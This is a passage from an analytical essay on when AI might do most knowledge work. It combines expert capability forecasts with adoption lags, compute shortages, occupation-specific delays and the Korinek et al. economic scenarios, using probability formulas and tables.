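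An estimate based on actual use gives a similar answer. Epoch AI reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from Claude Opus 4.7. If 100 million people used that much, they would need 5.8 billion tokens a second. At the end of 2025, the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate about 500 million a second when running a somewhat smaller model on the long documents that agents work with. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will reach 5.8 billion at the end of 2027, but those 100 million people would use all of it.

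Demand has been growing about tenfold a year, so Epoch AI expects a shortage that raises the price of the largest models and pushes ordinary users towards smaller ones. Todd saw an early sign of this in spring 2026, when the cost of renting a chip rose 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. Benchmark prices can keep falling during such a shortage, because they measure the lowest price of a level of performance that AI reached earlier.

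A shortage of computing power would probably delay adoption by a few years at most. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Even at 2.6-fold a year, the low estimate of 14% would reach 95% in two years. The main risk is that AI companies keep the chips for themselves. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, covers how companies may shift computing power from customers to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. A software feedback loop could therefore make AI capable of whole jobs sooner but lengthen the delay before it is adopted.

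### Software, customer support, law and medicine

The lag will differ between occupations even if AI becomes able to do all of them in the same year. The ranges below are rough guesses at the lag before AI does most of each occupation's knowledge work.

| Occupation | What would speed up adoption | What would slow it down | Plausible lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Automatic tests, no licence, heavy use already | Security, and responsibility for failures | 1 to 3 years |
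| Customer support | Recorded conversations, easy trials, cheap mistakes | Customers who want a person | 1 to 4 years |
| Law | Work that is mostly text, high fees | Licensing, confidential files, errors that surface late | 3 to 8 years |
| Medicine | Staff shortages, large amounts of paperwork | Safety approval, liability, patients' privacy and trust | 2 to 4 years for paperwork, 8 to 15 for diagnosis and treatment decisions |

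Customer support suits gradual testing, partly because a wrong answer about a refund usually costs little to correct. A company can try AI on last year's conversations, then give it 5% of new ones and pass the difficult cases to a person. The company could then raise the AI's share every month without changing anything else. Some customers will insist on a person, but a company could keep a small team for them and still automate most of the work.

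A licensed professional has to take responsibility for legal advice and court documents. This protects lawyers' jobs more than their tasks, because one lawyer could sign work that AI had drafted. OpenAI's legal staff already use AI heavily. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role there had AI generate 13 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025. An ordinary law firm has less reason to adopt AI quickly, especially if it charges by the hour, and it has to keep its clients' information confidential.

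Medicine will probably take longest. Hospitals could automate notes and billing much as other offices would, but AI that chose treatments without a doctor would need safety evidence, new rules on liability and patients who accepted it. Examining patients and operating on them also involve physical work, which AI on a computer can't do.

### What it would take for most knowledge work to change in three years

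If AI did 2% of knowledge work when it first became able to do most of it, its share would have to almost triple every year to reach half within three years. AI companies' revenue and the capacity to run agents have both grown faster than that recently, so the pace is possible. But growth gets harder once the most eager employers have adopted AI.

Faster adoption depends most on people no longer having to check everything AI does. If checking and correcting its work takes 30% of the time the job used to take, one person can oversee the work of about three, and employers would have a strong reason to adopt it. If it takes 90%, they would save little, and many wouldn't adopt it. AI would also have to recognise the cases it can't handle, so that people could concentrate on those.

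For the drop-in argument to hold, the AI would have to learn a company's unwritten rules within weeks, from the documents and corrections a new employee would get, and use the company's existing software. Otherwise each employer would need its own long integration project. Current models don't meet these requirements for most jobs.

Finally, a model small enough to run in very large numbers would have to be able to do most of the work. The law would not have to change everywhere, because bookkeeping, programming, customer support and market research mostly require no licence, and licensed professionals could sign for work that AI did. AI would not have to get much cheaper per task either, since it already costs far less than a person where it works well. If AI met the requirements for reliability, learning and computing power, it could plausibly automate most knowledge work in three years,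 with medicine and parts of law following later. If people still had to check most of its output, automation would more plausibly take a decade or more.

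## How do capability and adoption estimates combine?

The date when AI does most knowledge work is the date it becomes capable of that work plus the time adoption takes. Forecasters have only probabilities for each, and the two may be linked, so they can't simply add two numbers. A forecast of sudden change also needs an estimate of how long the change takes once it begins.

### A fixed lag

Let C be the capability date, L the adoption lag and U the date of use, so that U = C + L. If the lag is certain to be L years, then

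P(U by year t) = P(C by year t − L)

The whole capability forecast simply moves L years later.

The median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP survey imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). If adoption takes another two years, the chance that AI does most knowledge work reaches about 20% in 2041. If it takes ten years, that date moves to 2049.

A longer lag between capability and adoption lowers the chance that AI does most knowledge work by a given date. If we spread the experts' probability evenly between the years they gave, the chance for 2050 is about 36% with a two-year lag and 22% with a ten-year lag.

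Three invented experts show how far off a product of two medians can be:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 20%. But the median expert's chance for 2039 is 12.5%. If A and C swapped their answers to the second question, that median would be 24%. Calculating the correct median therefore requires the individual answers.

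LEAP's strict definition of AGI also fits the question imperfectly, since AI that could do most knowledge work would probably exist before AI that met the definition. However, the definition allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Few employers would pay that, but prices would probably fall enough within a year or two.

### A lag that depends on how AI arrives

In reality the lag is uncertain, and it may depend on when AI becomes capable and on how that happens. Let M be the manner of arrival, such as a fast or a gradual take-off. Then

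P(U by t) = Σ P(C = c and M = m) × P(L ≤ t − c, given c and m)

For each manner of arrival and each capability year up to t, the forecaster multiplies the probability of that combination by the chance that the years remaining until t are enough for adoption, then adds up the results.

A fast take-off could shorten or lengthen the lag between AI becoming able to do most knowledge work and employers using it for that work. It might produce AI that can install itself in a company's systems, which would shorten the lag. But it would also give employers, regulators and chip makers less time to prepare. In a gradual take-off, employers could adapt along the way and be nearly ready when AI became able to do the last tasks.

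The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the capability date and the adoption delay separately in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

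The 25% estimate for 2027 is therefore about what AI could do. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten took it to mean that knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to bet against that at three to one. Another replied that Alexander's two estimates together imply only a one in sixteen chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AI replaces half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030.

If the gap is equally likely to be short whenever AGI arrives, the formula gives roughly one in sixteen, or about 6%. This figure leaves out futures in which AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and spreads even faster. Including them raises it to about 7%, again assuming that the probability is spread evenly between the published points.

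A link between the two estimates could matter much more. Alexander expects a short gap mainly because AI could organise its own adoption. If AGI arrives by 2027, it may well be because AI has greatly accelerated AI research, and such AI should soon be unusually good at organising its adoption. If half of the futures with AGI by 2027 have a gap of under three years, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030 is at least 12.5%. If regulation and unprepared employers meant that only a tenth of those futures had such a short gap, they would contribute only 2.5%. Both figures are consistent with Alexander's overall 25% for a short gap, because he doesn't say how the gap varies with the date of AGI.

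Alexander also describes his most likely scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. If the AGI date and the delay before automation are treated as independent, his own probabilities give only about a 25% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2039. The two are compatible, but someone who read only the scenario would probably overestimate the chance. Adding his medians (2034 for AGI, plus a ten-year delay) gives 2044, but that date is also misleading. Under his figures, the chance by then could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 55%, because he gives no probabilities for delays longer than ten years.

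Using a single lag can also mislead if better AI arrives before employers have finished adopting the first capable system. Alexander expects this, giving a 50% chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow AGI within four years. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031 and would take ten years to spread, but a better system arrives in 2035 and takes only two. AI then does most of the work in 2037 rather than 2041. Strictly, U is the earliest value of C + L among all systems that become available.

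### Which estimate matters most?

The chance that AI does most knowledge work depends on the deadline. The table gives that chance by the end of three different years, for fixed adoption lags of two, five and ten years.

| Capability forecast | Deadline | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | 2050 | 36% | 31% | 22% |
| Alexander | 2050 | Over 75% | 75% | 64% |
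| Alexander | 2037 | 52% | 43% | 25% |
| Alexander | 2030 | 29% | 0% | 0% |

For 2050, the capability forecast matters most. Replacing LEAP's forecast with Alexander's adds about 40 percentage points at any lag, though part of that difference comes from LEAP's stricter definition. Cutting the lag from ten years to two adds only 14 points to LEAP's figure. The lag matters most for 2030, because a five-year lag would rule out automation by then unless AI had been capable by 2025.

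The same applies to the most aggressive capability forecast, the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Multiplying this by Alexander's 25% chance of a gap under three years gives a 9% to 16% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this would reduce the estimate to 6% to 11%. Even if TED-AI were certain to exist before 2028, the chance would be only 25%. However, TED-AI would be more capable than Alexander's AGI, so the gap might be shorter.

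### Requiring the change itself to be short

AI could do most knowledge work by 2050 after twenty-five years of steady adoption, which nobody would call sudden. A forecaster therefore needs a limit on the length of the change, for example that AI goes from doing a tenth of knowledge work to doing half within three years. If C10 and L10 are the capability date and lag for a tenth of the work, and C50 and L50 are those for half, the length of the change is

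(C50 − C10) + (L50 − L10)

The time workplaces take to go from AI doing a tenth of the work to doing half equals the time AI takes to improve by that much, plus any change in the adoption lag. Suppose AI can do a tenth of the work in 2026 and half in 2032. If employers need five years to adopt the early, awkward tools but only two to adopt the later ones, AI does a tenth of the work in 2031 and half in 2034. Workplaces change in three years, although AI took six to improve. If the lag grows instead, workplaces change more slowly than AI improves. For example, if AI can do a tenth of the work in 2028 and half in 2030, but the lags are three years and ten years, the change in workplaces takes nine years, from 2031 to 2040.

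The chance of a sudden change by a given year is then

P(U by t) × P(the change is short, given U by t)

For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2040, and a 40% chance that, if this happens, the change takes under three years. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance of a sudden change by 2040, so halving either estimate would halve the result.

For a near deadline, the second number is close to 100%. AI does only a few percent of work now, so if it did half by the end of 2030, the change would almost have to be sudden. So nearly all of the 7% from Alexander's estimates would count as sudden automation. For a deadline of 2050, the second number could be quite low, which would make the chance of sudden automation much smaller than the chance of automation.

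### What forecasters expect if AI advances fast

The survey of economists asked respondents to assume that AI reached the rapid scenario by 2030 and then to forecast the US economy. Since the question fixes the capability date, the answers should reveal something about the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median forecasts:

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 | White-collar share of labour force, 2050 |
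|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% | 20% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 16% |

The groups differ most over growth. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% in about 13. The economists' forecasts assuming rapid progress imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their forecasts without that assumption. For the AI experts, the difference is about 50%.

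White-collar workers (here, people in business and analytical jobs) made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025. Economists expect that share to be almost the same twenty years after AI becomes able to do nearly all white-collar work. They also expect fewer adults to be in the labour force, so the share of all adults in white-collar jobs would fall from about 12.8% to 11%, or by about a seventh. The AI experts' median forecasts imply a fall of about a quarter, and the superforecasters' medians imply a fall of about a third.

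As with the participation forecast, either a very long lag or a lot of new work for people could explain the economists' answer. Telling the two apart requires a model that separates what AI can do from what people use it for.

### A model with capability and use kept separate

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built such a model for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. It treats the US economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, each of which people perform many times. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62.4% of workers, and only their tasks are open to AI. The model then proceeds in steps:

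1. AI can help with or take over a share m of all the tasks that workers do.
2. People or companies use AI on a share d of the occasions when those tasks come up, so AI is involved in m × d of all work.
3. Each use lowers the cost of the task by an amount a, measured in logarithms. An a of 0.8 makes the work about 2.2 times as productive.
4. AI does some of this work alone and helps a person with the rest. Some of the tasks it takes over may lead to new tasks for people.
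5. Displaced workers look for other jobs, which takes longer if they have to change occupation.

Productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. In the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14% by the start of 2030 (the exact solution is 13.4%). GDP rises by much more, to 32% above its path without AI, because AI that replaces workers needs chips and other equipment, and investment in this equipment makes the country's capital stock 56% larger.

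| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work AI can affect | 22% | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Annual GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The mid-2026 values come from Claude usage data and a Census Bureau survey of businesses. The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) says the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the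 data.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI is involved in slightly less than half of cognitive work at the start of 2030. It does 90% of that work alone, so it has fully automated about 43% of all cognitive work.

### The lags in each scenario

Korinek and colleagues don't state a lag between capability and use, but their equations can be used to calculate one. m and d follow S-shaped curves through their 2026 and 2030 values, with m levelling off at all cognitive work and d at every occasion. The capability date for half of cognitive work is when m reaches half of its ceiling, and the date of use is when m × d reaches that same level. Most of these dates require extending the curves beyond 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop there largely because their model leaves out advances in robots.

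| Scenario | AI can affect half of cognitive work | AI is used for half | Lag | Time for use to rise from a tenth to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Substantial | Early 2030 | Late 2032 | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Modest | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 | 5.2 years | 8.9 years |

By the three-year standard, only the extreme scenario is sudden, though the substantial one comes close. All three lags, even the one meant to represent business as usual, are short compared with the lag for electric motors. This is partly because the curves assume that AI will eventually be used whenever it can be and that nothing interrupts its spread. The lags would also be longer for full automation, since the model includes work that people do with AI's help. The scenarios therefore illustrate a two-year lag but are not evidence that the lag will be that short.

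The lag also varies with the work. AI could affect 22% of cognitive work in mid-2026. Companies would take about two years to use it for that share in the extreme scenario, four in the substantial one and nine in the modest one.

A survey for the same paper asked 10,980 American adults for their own inputs. The median answers imply that AI will be able to do about 70% of cognitive work by 2030, and that people will use it for 40% of what it can do. Multiplying these gives 28% of cognitive work, more than in the substantial scenario, though this is another product of medians. Anthropic adds that about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, which doesn't mean the scenario has a 10% chance of happening.

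### What growth and jobs reveal about the lag

The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario covers only the last twelve months before 2030. Growth averages about 7% a year over the six years from the start of 2024, which is still about twice the 3.3% that economists expect for 2025 to 2029 under the rapid scenario. AI isn't clearly more capable in the extreme scenario than in the rapid one, which also includes highly skilled robots, so most of the difference in growth must come from how much people use AI and how much they gain from it.

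The model's results can be used to estimate roughly how much AI use the long-term growth forecasts imply. Each percentage point of all work that people do with AI raises GDP by about 0.4% in the modest scenario, 0.7% in the substantial one and 1.1% in the extreme one. At the highest rate, the economists' forecast of a 25% larger economy would require AI to be involved in about 37% of cognitive work by 2050, so the lag before it is involved in half would exceed twenty years. At the lowest rate, the same forecast would require AI to be involved in all cognitive work, so adoption could have been much faster but raised GDP less. The AI experts' forecast requires about three quarters of cognitive work even at the highest rate. These comparisons are loose because the economists' ordinary forecasts already include some AI and their rapid scenario includes robots.

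Low growth is weak evidence of a long lag between capability and adoption, because growth also depends on how easily companies can obtain more capital. Korinek and colleagues find that, for the same level of AI use, GDP in the extreme scenario could be anywhere from 21% to 43% above its path without AI.

Employment is an even worse guide to how much work AI is doing. If the wages of cognitive workers adjusted immediately, their unemployment rate in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% below its path without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 24%, even though AI would be doing the same share of the work. A bet on Alexander's forecast should therefore be based on how much work AI does, since unemployment could stay low even if he is right.

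Direct measurements of m and d would be the most useful data, and they could soon distinguish between the scenarios. AI was involved in about 2% of cognitive work in mid-2026. By the start of 2028, that share would reach about 4% in the modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and 12% in the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek likewise expects the next year or two to reveal how quickly AI is improving and spreading through the economy.
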